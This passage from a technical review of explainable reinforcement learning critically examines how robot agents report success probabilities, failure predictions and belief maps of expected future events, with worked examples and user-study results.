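| No randomness: introspection-based | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
| No randomness: noise control | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| 10% randomness: learning-based | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| 10% randomness: introspection-based | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| 10% randomness: noise control | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

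The introspective formula came closest to the baseline in every comparison, with typical gaps of 7 to 10 points, compared with 10 to 13 for the learning-based method. This is not very surprising, since the formula's shape was chosen to match the baseline. In the random version, the learning-based error for going right, 0.0171, was slightly larger than the control's 0.0166, so for that action the P-table agreed with the baseline no better than a noisy copy did.

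The methods' estimates also correlated strongly with one another during training, but any measures that rise as a robot learns would correlate to some extent.

In the random version, the P-table settled slightly above the baseline. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the P-table's lack of a discount, but the memory-based count has no discount either. A more likely reason is that the P-table gives more weight to recent episodes, while the memory-based count weighs failures from early training as heavily as recent successes.

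The methods' estimates differed most for a bad action. In room 1, the left door leads out of the building. After 300 episodes of the random version, the memory-based method estimated the chance of success for going left at 4.76 per cent, the learning-based method at 14.60 per cent and the introspective formula at 22.67 per cent. The real chance can't exceed 10 per cent, because nine left moves in ten end the episode in failure. For going right, the estimates were 86.91, 93.75 and 85.93 per cent respectively. All three methods therefore support the same explanation of why the robot went right, but their estimates for going left differ almost fivefold.

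Cruz and colleagues also repeated the room task with a real robot and one user, as a proof of concept. They prepared two explanations for the robot's first move. One cited a Q-value of 0.744 and the other a 95.8 per cent chance of success, but their formula gives 93.6 per cent for that Q-value.

### The sorting arm

For a harder task, they used only the introspective formula. A simulated robot arm with a suction pad has to move six objects from a central table to the correct one of two side tables. It can grab, drop, move left or move right. Its state is a 64-by-64-pixel camera image, and a neural network estimates the Q-values. The arm receives a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, for a maximum of 3. Sorting an object wrongly brings a penalty of 1 and ends the episode, and the arm loses 0.01 for every step after the eighteenth.

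Cruz and colleagues trained ten arms for 300 episodes and averaged their values for the starting position. During training, the Q-value for grabbing an object ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, which the formula converted to a chance of success of roughly 50 to 60 per cent. The arm's estimates of 59 per cent for grabbing and 38 per cent for moving left come from the end of this training. With R at 3, a Q-value of 0.45 gives 59 per cent.

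The design of the network makes that figure hard to interpret. Its last layer is a *softmax*, a function that turns the four outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can't be proper estimates of a total reward that may reach 3. The highest possible output is 1, which the formula converts to 76 per cent, so the arm could never report more than that, even for the move that completes the task. If the output for grabbing goes up, the outputs for other actions must go down, even if those actions are no less likely to succeed.

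### Adapting the methods to other tasks

Some tasks have no end, and so no final reward to use as R. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the largest reward available in a single step. The paper tests this on Space Invaders, an Atari game in which the player shoots at rows of alien ships. Nine agents trained for 50 million steps with Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to Q-learning, and all nine learned to destroy the rows.

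At the start of the game, the average Q-values of the six actions lay between 6.85 and 7.15, which the formula converted to chances of success between 67.8 and 68.8 per cent. Telling a user that the agent fired because firing was one percentage point more likely to succeed would not explain much. Ayala and colleagues accept that such similar figures are hard to use in contrastive explanations. They suggest that in a game this complex, almost any first action can still lead to success.

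The percentages also depend on the choice of R. Ordinary ships are worth between 5 and 30 points, and the published figures fit an R of 30. But a rare extra ship is worth 200 points, and with an R of 200 the same Q-values would give chances of about 27 per cent.

In *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* (2022), Portugal, Cruz and colleagues tested the learning-based and introspection-based methods on a car-racing game. Each state consists of three successive images, so there are too many states to list in a table, and a second neural network replaces the P-table.

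They first trained this network with the success flag and no discount, but its outputs did not stay between 0 and 1. They then added a *sigmoid*, a function that squeezes any number into that range, but the estimate stayed at 0.6 throughout training. Finally, they kept the sigmoid but trained the network on the game's reward with a discount, as for Q-values. The output lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but the network no longer learns from whether the car finished a lap.

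The introspective formula also needed changing, because the upper limit of 1 interfered with the results. Portugal and colleagues replaced the limits with a rescaling:

new value = (old value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The lowest value in the set now always becomes 0 and the highest 1. A result of 62 per cent is an action's position between those two values, and it may be far from the action's chance of success.

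Over five training runs of 500 episodes, the second network's average estimate reached 75 per cent and the introspective formula's 62 per cent. Portugal and colleagues believe the network gives the better estimate and recommend it where computing power allows, but they did not compare either figure with a count of completed laps. The network used about 7 per cent more memory, and processor use was similar.

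A drone required a different change. In the simulation that Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022) describe in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, a drone searches a 40-metre square for a mailbox, moving one metre at a time. Penalties for moving away from the mailbox or trying to leave the square make some Q-values negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. They therefore rescale the Q-values in each state before applying the formula:

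Q′ = (Q − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q) × (R − b)

The lowest and highest Q-values are those observed for any action in that state, and b is a small constant. Near the bottom-right corner, the trained drone could report a 97 per cent chance of success for moving left and 88 per cent for moving right, towards the edge. Schroeter and colleagues think both figures are high because the task is easy and a wrong move doesn't end the episode. The formula probably also raises them, since an action whose rescaled value is only half of R still gets 85 per cent.

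In a version of the task that never ends, where a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one, R is the largest single-step reward. Near the top-left corner, the drone could report a 95 per cent chance of success for moving right and 86 per cent for moving forward.

Rescaling can make an agent report a high chance of success even when it has not learned the task. If all the Q-values in a state lie between −100 and −60, rescaling raises the −60 to almost R, and the drone reports a chance of nearly 100 per cent for that action. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can report high chances without having learned the task.

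The memory-based method has its own difficulty when a task has several stages. In *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to steer a spaceship on a grid of 100 squares. The ship has to escape some black holes, collect a shield and then enter a wormhole. They trained each stage separately and kept a count of successes for each. In one square, for example, the agent could explain that it went down because this gave a 60 per cent chance of escaping the black holes, compared with 25 per cent for going left.

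Muñoz and colleagues averaged the three tables to estimate the chance of completing the whole mission, but the average does not give that chance. If the ship already has the shield, moving into the wormhole is certain to complete the mission, and the table for the last stage correctly shows 100 per cent. The averaged table shows less because it includes the chances for stages the ship has already finished.

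### Success probabilities in newer systems

Some newer systems use the estimated chance of success to learn or choose actions. *Q-Transformer* (2023) describes a learning method for real robots that suits tasks with a single reward between 0 and 1 per episode. A sigmoid keeps the Q-value of each action in the same range, so researchers can read it as a probability of success. Unlike the values in the sorting arm's network, the values for different actions don't have to add up to 1. This reading is exact only without a discount, because a discount gives a distant success a lower value than a near one. A percentage taken from these Q-values would describe something the robot uses to choose its actions, unlike a percentage from a separate P-table.

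*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* uses the estimated probability of success as a reward during training, so the robot gets feedback throughout a task, before it succeeds or fails. The paper does not present the estimate to users as an explanation.

People seem to want robots to report such estimates. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots controlled by foundation models, large general-purpose networks that can attempt many tasks on request. The researchers recruited 112 people online and 14 in person, none of them roboticists. The online participants judged whether they would want a robot to do various household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. Before each task, they saw different combinations of information,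 including the robot's estimated chance of success, its most likely way of failing and its record on a similar task.

Each kind of information made participants more likely to feel that they knew enough to assess the robot, and success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures. Participants wanted both the robot's own estimate and real results from earlier tests. In the online study, however, Sheidlower and colleagues took measured success rates from published tests and presented them as the robot's own estimates. This ensured that the estimates were accurate, but the robots had not produced any themselves.

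## Whether the stated chances of success are true

Cruz and colleagues found that their three estimates of a robot's chance of success roughly agree, but all three could still be wrong. In a simple task with a known chance of success, we can calculate how far off an estimate is.

### Distance reported as risk

Suppose a robot always reaches its goal, its only reward is 1 on arrival, gamma is 0.9 and σ is 0. With n steps of delay the Q-value is 0.9ⁿ, and the introspective formula becomes

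P̂ = ½ × log₁₀(0.9ⁿ) + 1 = 1 − n/43.7

A robot that is 20 steps from a goal and certain to reach it reports a 54 per cent chance of success, although the true chance is 100 per cent.

The formula also hides most of the real risk. If an action either succeeds at once or fails and earns nothing, its Q-value equals its chance of success, and the formula converts it as follows:

| Real chance | Reported chance |
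|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% |

A 20 per cent risk of failure lowers the reported figure by about five points, roughly as much as two extra steps of distance. The formula lowers the figure too much for distance and too little for risk, so the errors can cancel. For an action with an 80 per cent chance of success, the reported figure is about right if the goal is six or seven steps away.

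This helps explain why the formula did well in the six-room building. The table there is three moves from the starting room, which means two steps of delay. Distance alone can therefore lower the figure by less than five points, so a longer building would have been a harder test.

### A short, risky route and a long, safe one

Now the robot has a choice between two routes. The short route has two steps of delay and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, with no reward for failure. The long route has eight steps of delay and always succeeds.

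| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of success | 80% | 100% |
| Q-value | 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 | 0.9⁸ = 0.430 |
| Introspective formula | 91% | 82% |
| P-table, fully trained | 80% | 100% |

The robot takes the short route because that route has the higher Q-value. The formula's percentages are consistent with this choice, but they are wrong and rank the routes in the wrong order. The P-table's percentages are correct, but the robot never uses them to choose a route, so they cannot explain its choice.

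The discount is the real reason the robot takes the short route. The long route takes six more steps, so with a gamma of 0.9 the robot prefers the short route whenever that route's chance of success is above 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. With a gamma of 0.99, the threshold would be 94 per cent and the robot would take the long route. A true explanation therefore has to mention delay, for example "I prefer an 80 per cent chance in two steps to certain success in eight."

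A robot with both tables could produce that sentence by dividing the Q-value by the P-value, which removes the chance of failure and leaves only the discount. For the short route, 0.648 / 0.8 is 0.81, or 0.9², so the route takes two steps. The result is only a kind of average if the number of steps varies between runs, and the method fails if the robot earns other rewards along the way.

### Two ways to get a true percentage

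If the only reward is 1 for success, the Q-value is already a probability, that of succeeding before a random cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 overview of the field, describes discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) gives a precise version, in which maximising a discounted value means maximising the probability of reaching a target before such a cut-off.

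The short route's Q-value of 0.648 is the robot's chance of arriving if there were a one in ten chance of somebody switching it off at every step. For the long route, the robot's chance of arriving is 43 per cent. These figures are true and determine the robot's choice. Calculating them takes no logarithm, but the owner has to imagine an interruption that will probably never happen.

Alternatively, the designer can change the robot's objective. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when episodes end on success, a discounted objective can favour earlier success even if the probability of success is the same. Setting gamma to 1 removes this bias. The Q-values in the example would then be 0.8 and 1, the robot would take the long route, and "it has the better chance of success" would be the true reason. But the robot would also have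 no incentive to finish sooner. Cruz and colleagues keep the discount in their Q-values because it helps learning converge.

The formula has a reasonable defence. Its stated aim is a "plausible and practical means" of explaining behaviour, and it ranks actions in the same order as the Q-values, so someone who only wants to know which action the robot valued more gets the right answer. But "an 89.7% probability of reaching the table" is a claim about the world, and a listener may rely on it when deciding whether to send the robot at all. A phrase such as "slightly better than going left" would convey the ranking without making that claim.

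### Penalties, baselines and printing errors

Penalties distort the percentages further. In the six-room building, leaving through an exit earns −1. An action with an even chance of reaching the table or leaving the building then has a Q-value of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The formula can't convert this value because zero has no logarithm, and it converts Q-values just above zero to 0 per cent. If leaving earned 0 instead, the formula would give 85 per cent for the same action. When failure is more likely than success, the Q-value is negative and the formula fails unless the designer first rescales the values, as Schroeter and colleagues did.

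The memory-based count is a poor test of such figures because it includes failures from early in training. A better check would be to stop the learning and run the finished policy many times after each possible first move. If 800 of 1,000 runs succeeded, the real chance would probably be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80 per cent.

Cruz and colleagues report a 95.8 per cent chance of success for the real robot's first move, but the formula cannot give a figure that high. With a gamma of 0.9, no first move in that building can have a Q-value above 0.81, which converts to 95.4 per cent.

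### What people thought of the percentages

Ayala and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was still unclear how much a probability of success makes an agent's behaviour easier to understand, and they proposed a user study. Cruz and colleagues published one in 2022. They recruited 228 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the 183 who remained after excluding those who finished in less than five minutes.

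Each participant judged eight explanations, covering two actions in each of four settings: a grid, the simulated building, the sorting arm and a real robot in a copy of the building. Participants saw images or videos of the situation before and after each action, then read a question put to the robot and the robot's answer. The answer cited either Q-values or chances of success, chosen at random. Participants rated each explanation from 0 ("not at all useful") to 10 ("extremely useful").

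Cruz and colleagues compared people who rated their own expertise in machine learning at 0 to 2 with people who rated it at 8 to 10. Their average ratings were:

| Group | Q-value explanations | Percentage explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 84 non-experts | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Non-experts also rated contrastive explanations with percentages slightly higher than those covering only the chosen action, 7.88 against 7.25. Experts preferred those covering only the chosen action, 8.58 against 8.15.

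The paper's statistical tests compare each explanation type's ratings, for each action, with 5, the midpoint of the scale, to check whether people were rating at random. All the differences from 5 were significant, but the tests do not compare the two types with each other. Non-experts almost certainly preferred the type they rated higher, since the gap was more than five points. For the 22 experts, the gap was about one point, and tests against the midpoint cannot show whether it is more than chance.

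The wording may also have affected the ratings. The percentage explanations mention the goal, as in "reaching the table", while the Q-value explanations do not. People may have rated the percentage explanations as more useful partly because they were reminded what the robot was trying to do. A fairer comparison would mention the goal in both.

The study mainly measured how useful people found the explanations. Participants could not check whether the percentages were accurate, so their ratings could not have revealed an error. For the sorting arm, one explanation gave a Q-value of 0.237 for moving right, and the alternative gave a 55.1 per cent chance of completing the task. But with R at 3, the formula gives 44.9 per cent. Half the logarithm of 0.237/3 is −0.551, so somebody may have dropped the minus sign and forgotten to add the 1. As a result, people who saw the percentage read that the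 arm would probably succeed, although by the formula it would probably fail.

### Predicting failure from a robot's activations

More recent research trains a separate network to predict failure from a robot's internal activations, then checks the predictions against what happened. Much of it concerns *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models often learn by imitating demonstrations, so they have no Q-values to convert. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that imitation does not explicitly teach a model whether its behaviour will succeed.

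Some of these models give each possible action a probability, which looks like a measure of confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) was the first study of whether this confidence matches success, and found that it was poorly calibrated. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why. While an arm moves with nothing in its gripper, it makes no difference whether the gripper opens or closes. If the human demonstrators opened and closed it at random, the model will have low confidence in either action, even though neither puts the task at risk.

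*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) examines the activations in the model's last layer, just before it produces a movement. In a plot of these activations for a set of simulated tasks, those from failing attempts were in the same region even when the tasks differed. In one attempt, the activations moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

Gu and colleagues then trained a small network on these activations. Someone labels each recorded attempt as a success or a failure, and the network learns to score failures high and successes low. The labels don't need to include when the attempt went wrong. To test whether the network had learned something general, they kept some tasks out of training.

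The tests measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. Across the simulated tests, the two versions of SAFE averaged 77 and 78 per cent on unseen tasks, while the best alternative averaged 74. Methods based on the model's action probabilities averaged between 54 and 62 per cent in the two settings where they applied. The model's activations clearly contained information about failure that its action probabilities largely lacked.

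A score that ranks attempts well need not be a probability. One version of SAFE adds a number to its score at every step, so the score can rise far above 1. Gu and colleagues use successful attempts to set an alarm threshold for such scores, so that at most a chosen share of similar successes would trigger a false alarm.

### From a score to a probability

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues wanted the output to be a true chance of success. They use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. They prove that the prediction with the lowest Brier score is the expected total reward without a discount. If the only reward is 1 for success, this expected total is the probability of success under the current policy.

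Their training method closely resembles the P-table's update, but they test the results on attempts that were not part of the training data.

One set of recordings from a real robot arm contained equal numbers of successes and failures. On unseen tasks, the version of SAFE that reads activations in sequence had a Brier score of 0.288, which is worse than always answering 50 per cent. With the new training method, the same network scored 0.215, which is only modestly better than that constant guess.

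A predictor can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which attempts fail. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated an attempt's chance of success from how closely it resembled successful demonstrations. They compared this method with a predictor that gave the average success rate for every attempt. On a model that succeeded about nine times in ten, the constant predictor was better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.017 between stated and observed success rates, compared with 0.062 for VLAConf. But its ROC-AUC for spotting failures was 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while VLAConf's was about 88 per cent.

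VLAConf was less impressive on a real robot, in 151 attempts at three tasks. Its Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Predicting each task's overall success rate for every attempt would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.25. Nobody knows the overall rate in advance, so the comparison is a little unfair to VLAConf, but its predictions for individual attempts brought no visible gain in accuracy.

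A prediction also has to come early enough to be useful. Gu and colleagues' main measure uses the highest score from the whole attempt, so detecting a dropped pot counts even after it has fallen. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network only on what happens up to the failure, and count an alarm only if it comes by then. Random alarms would score about 20 per cent on their measure. On simulated tasks that needed an unfamiliar skill, their network scored 39 per cent and SAFE scored 30. On unseen tasks with a real robot, the scores were about 26 and 25 per cent, so neither method gave much early warning.

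How well these predictors work also depends on their setting. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues moved one from simulated tasks to a different, real robot, its ROC-AUC was about 54 per cent.

### What a failure score leaves unexplained

A failure score shows how an attempt is going. The owner can't use it to find out why the robot reached left rather than right, because it doesn't compare the two movements.

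The policy also may not use the information that the score picks up. In two of Gu and colleagues' examples, the robot missed an object and went on to the placing movement even though the failure score rose past its threshold. The forecast "This attempt is probably failing" was correct and required privileged access to the activations, but it cannot have been the reason for the placing movement. Only an intervention on the activations could show whether they affect the movement at all.

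The owner also can't learn from the score what is going wrong. Podolinsky and colleagues' network therefore chooses among ten types of failure, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress, though even a correct choice wouldn't explain why the grasp failed. On unseen tasks with a real robot, its first choice was only 8 per cent more accurate, in relative terms, than always naming the most common type.

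A predicted chance of success can explain an action if the robot uses it to choose that action. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tried this in simulation. At each step, the robot model proposed ten possible actions, the simulator computed the immediate result of each, and the system chose the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three unseen tasks, the success rate reached 55 per cent, which they report as a 13 per cent improvement over the unmodified model. "It had the highest predicted chance of success" therefore truly explains why the system chose that action over the other nine, even when the prediction is wrong. The method needs a simulator that can predict the result of each action, which a robot in a real kitchen does not have.

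## Recording what the agent expects to happen while it learns

An accurate estimate of a robot's chance of success doesn't show how the robot expects to succeed. If a robot taxi reports a 90 per cent chance of delivering its passenger, that figure doesn't show which streets it will take or whether it will stop for fuel. Yau and colleagues want an agent to be able to answer the question "what did you think would happen?", so during training their method records the future events that contribute to each Q-value. Here, an agent "expects" an event only in the sense that the event contributes to its learned estimates.

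### The belief map

Yau and colleagues call this record a *belief map* and write it H. Every action in every state has its own map. The map lists all the states and actions in the task, with the number of times the agent expects each to occur, counting later occurrences for less. For a fully trained corridor robot, three tiles from its charger and with a gamma of 0.9, the map for rolling forward has four entries above zero:

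| Expected event | Discounted visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls forward, three tiles away | 1 | 0 |
| Rolls forward, two tiles away | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rolls forward, one tile away | 0.81 | 0 |
| Plugs in at the charger | 0.729 | 1 |

Multiplying the visits in each row by the reward and adding the results gives 0.729, the Q-value. The map therefore splits the Q-value into the events that produced it, and the owner can see that the robot expects to go straight to the charger.

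Like Q-values, the entries are not generally probabilities. The discount lowers them, and an entry can exceed 1 if the agent expects to return to a state. An entry is a probability only if gamma is 1 and the event can happen at most once.

Each entry is a *general value function*, a learned prediction of how much of a chosen feature will accumulate under a policy. The feature here is visits to one state and action, while the P-table of Cruz and colleagues predicts only success. Peter Dayan introduced tables of expected visits in 1993 as the *successor representation*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) also calculates Q-values by multiplying expected visits by rewards. Yau and colleagues use such a table for explanation, and their update rule keeps it consistent with the Q-values.

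The update for the belief map has the same form as the Q-learning update, but with a single visit in place of the reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α·[1(s, a) + γ·H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

The next state is s′, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value there. The term 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. The agent never uses the map H to choose an action, so keeping it doesn't change what the agent learns or does.

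The main drawback is memory use. A task with 162 states and 2 actions needs 324 Q-values and 324 maps, and the maps have 324 entries each, or nearly 105,000 in total.

### Why the map and the Q-values agree

Yau and colleagues call a belief map *consistent* if multiplying it by the rewards gives the Q-value, for every state and action:

Q(s, a) = sum over all states x and actions b of [ visits to (x, b) in H(s, a) × reward for (x, b) ]

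They prove that this holds at every moment of training, not just at the end. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the equation holds at the start and that no update can break it:

1. Before training, every entry in both tables is 0, so the equation reads 0 = 0.
2. Suppose the equation holds before some move. The new map is a blend of the old map, one visit to the current state and action, and the discounted map for the best next action. Multiplied by the rewards, these become the old Q-value, the reward r and the discounted Q-value of the best next action.
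3. Q-learning blends exactly those quantities, in the same proportions, to get the new Q-value. The equation therefore still holds after the move, and after every later one.

Suppose the corridor robot learns with an α of 0.3. After its first successful plug-in, the Q-value for plugging in is 0.3, and the map for that action contains 0.3 visits to it. On the next run, the Q-value for rolling onto the charger's tile rises to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.081, and so does the plug-in entry in the map for that move. Both figures are far below the fully trained 0.9, so the map is a poor forecast at this stage, but it still accounts exactly for the Q-value because the two match.

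If either table starts with other numbers, the first step of the proof fails. Yau and colleagues note that a map with random starting values will still converge to the true visits, but the equation may not hold before it converges. The proof also requires each state-action pair to have a fixed reward.

The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, because their starting weights are random. Updating a deep network for one state also changes its output for others, so the Q-values and the belief map, which come from separate networks, can come to disagree even if they agree at first. Yau and colleagues warn that a map from a deep network could misrepresent an agent's intentions and lead somebody to "correct" behaviour that needed no correction.

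Checking the equation on a finished agent tests only the entries for events with a nonzero reward. In the corridor, that is only the plug-in entry, so a map that showed the robot taking a different path of the same length would pass. With tables, the other entries can be trusted because they come from the same sequence of updates as the Q-values, but with a deep network there is no such guarantee.

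### What an outsider can recover after training

Yau and colleagues back their claim that the map has to be built during training with a theorem. It states that, in any task with more than one best policy, nobody can produce an explanation of this kind afterwards. Their proof uses a small task with no discount. From the start, the agent can go up or down, and it then chooses between up and down once more. The final reward is 2 for making the same choice twice and 1 otherwise. A fully trained agent has these Q-values:

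| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| After going up | 2 | 1 |
| After going down | 1 | 2 |

The start state has a value of 2 whichever route the agent takes, so the route can't be inferred from that value. Chance can hide information in the same way. A Q-value of 1 may mean that the agent expects a guaranteed reward of 1, or a 50% chance of a reward of 2 and otherwise nothing. A belief map would distinguish the two cases, with one expected visit to the smaller reward in the first and half an expected visit to the larger reward in the second.

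The proof establishes less than the theorem states. Yau and colleagues consider someone who sees only a single value, but someone with the whole table and a model of the task could trace the agent's routes. The table shows that once the agent has gone up, it will go up again. It doesn't show how the agent breaks the tie at the start, but the belief maps don't either, because each action available at the start has its own map.

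An outsider with the full table of Q-values and an accurate model can calculate every expected visit. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Combining the policy with the model gives a table P, which holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The expected future visits are P + γP² + γ²P³ and so on. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) gives this total in closed form as P(I − γP)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. For the trained corridor robot, this calculation recovers the same route as the belief map.

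However, this calculation shows what the policy will do from now on, not what shaped the Q-values during training. The two are the same if the agent has learned the task fully and the task has not changed. If the agent has learned badly, multiplying the calculated visits by the rewards gives a different number from its Q-value. The outsider can then tell that the Q-value is wrong, but needs the belief map to find out which expected events made it wrong.

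Anyone with a complete log of training could recover even this information later by rerunning the updates to H, because those updates use only the agent's moves, the learning settings and the Q-values.

The theorem also doesn't rule out reading an agent's plans from inside its network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a chosen fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later and from which direction. Together, these predictions showed the agent's planned route.

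Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. They designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and it normally took the short path. They altered the activations to represent the short path as squares the agent would never enter, and to steer it towards the start of the long path. When they altered the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for alterations based on untrained probes. When they tried to change the agent's route for pushing a box, the success rates were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The plan they read out therefore affects what the agent does, unlike a belief map that the policy never uses.

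Some agents plan explicitly by simulating possible moves in a learned model of the task before choosing one. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) predicted the next five moves of one such agent, MuZero, in Sokoban. Their predictor got all five right 40 per cent of the time when it had only the current state and action, and 87 per cent of the time when it also had MuZero's plan.

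### What the maps showed

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on three standard exercises, starting with a simplified game of blackjack. The player can take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"), and goes bust, losing the game, if their cards total more than 21. The result of sticking depends on the dealer's cards, so the researchers added separate states for winning, drawing, losing and going bust, which gave every state a fixed reward. They set gamma, the discount factor, to 1.

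The agent trained for 500,000 games. For a hand of 10 against a dealer's 7, its map for hitting showed that it expected to keep taking cards until its total was high. The map also had a peak at 20, because tens and face cards all count as 10.

A second agent learned from a small, fixed set of recorded moves and played badly. For a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5, busts made up a larger share of the expected outcomes in its map for hitting than in the well-trained agent's map. Yau and colleagues conclude that the agent stuck too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust. No single card can take a hand of 7 past 21, so the expected busts must come from later cards.

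A short record can produce such an error. On a total of 15, any card worth 7 or more means going bust, which has a chance of 7 in 13, or about 54 per cent. Suppose the record contains only ten hits on 15, and eight of them went bust. An agent that learns only from these will behave as if the risk were 80 per cent. Its Q-value for hitting will be too low, and its belief map will show the overestimated risk that explains this. Although the map misstates the real odds, it accurately reflects what the agent learned, so an engineer can use it to find the fault. The engineer could confirm the diagnosis by adding more typical hits to the record, retraining the agent and seeing whether it takes more cards.

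In the taxi exercise, which has 500 states, a taxi has to fetch a passenger and drive around obstacles to a destination. Early in a trip, the map shows several possible routes on top of one another, including the outward and return journeys. As the taxi gets closer to its goal, these narrow to the single shortest path. Deep networks gave similar but fuzzier maps.

Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive explanation. In one position, the taxi's best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes, so the ambiguity in the theorem occurs in practice. In another, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck. Because of the consistency equation, the difference between two maps, multiplied by the rewards, equals the difference between the two Q-values. For the corridor robot, the plug-in entry is 0.729 after rolling forward and 0.590 after rolling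 back, and this gap of 0.139 is the only reason forward has the higher value.

### Why a simulation can give a different answer

One could also predict what an agent will do by running its finished policy in a simulator. This *forward simulation* can differ from the belief map even if both are correct.

The clearest case is cart-pole, the pole-balancing exercise. Yau and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 162 bins, and the agent knew only which bin it was in. The physics involves no chance, so a simulation from the same starting point gives the same path every time, but the belief map showed a much wider spread of future states. They think this is because slightly different starting points share a bin but lead to very different futures. The map averages over all the runs that looked the same to the agent, rather than describing the particular run being simulated.

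A mismatch can also arise when the task changes after training. If somebody moves the corridor robot's charger, a simulation of the new corridor will show the robot rolling to the old spot and failing to charge. The map will still show it plugging in, because the robot learned its Q-values with the charger in the old spot. Other causes Yau and colleagues list are randomness in the task, biases in the learning method and learning from stored moves, as in the blackjack example. They intend the map to describe what the agent learned in training, not how it will behave in use, so the simulation is more useful to somebody standing in the robot's path.

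### A separate predictor for each source of reward

Most people can't use a map with thousands of entries. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits small tasks that are easy to draw, and suggest replacing the states with a short list of concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) keep far less information, with one prediction for each source of reward.

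They call these predictions *influence predictors*. In a room with a goal and some dangerous objects, one predictor covers the goal and another the dangers. Each learns from the agent's own moves during training but receives only the rewards from its own source, with any minus sign removed:

U(s, a) ← |r| + γ × highest U in the next state

If someone asks why the agent went down instead of up, the system simulates both paths and averages each predictor along each path. It then fills in a sentence, for example that going up leads past the stairs and "going down feels safer". Like a forward simulation, this requires a simulator or a model of the task.

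The last part of the update rule greatly affects what the predictors mean. A belief map is updated using the action the agent would choose next, while an influence predictor is updated using the action that is best for its own source. The predictor for stairs therefore estimates how soon an agent trying to fall down them could do so. Its value is high beside the stairs even if the real agent never falls, so it measures closeness to danger rather than how much the agent expects to be harmed.

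In this room, the agent also used a different discount from the predictors, with a gamma of 0.99 rather than 0.5. A reward 20 steps away keeps about 82 per cent of its value under the agent's discount, but only about a millionth under the predictors'. A distant goal may therefore determine the agent's choice but be missing from the explanation.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors by subtracting dangers from goals, then measured how often the resulting action matched the agent's. The actions matched 72 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when a trained classifier combined the predictors instead. In states where at least one predictor's output was above 0.1, they matched 83 per cent of the time.

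In Crafter, a survival game resembling Minecraft, they trained 15 predictors for achievements such as collecting coal. Over nine runs, the predictors' combined value differed from the agent's own by about 3 per cent on average. The closer match probably comes from a different training method. The predictors shared the agent's discount and learned the value of what the agent actually did, so their values should add up to the agent's total.

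Their user study had 81 participants, who watched the agent in the simple room and predicted whether it would go up or down. The experimenters arranged for everybody's first guess to be wrong, by deciding afterwards which objects were dangerous. Participants then saw one type of explanation, or none, and made two more predictions:

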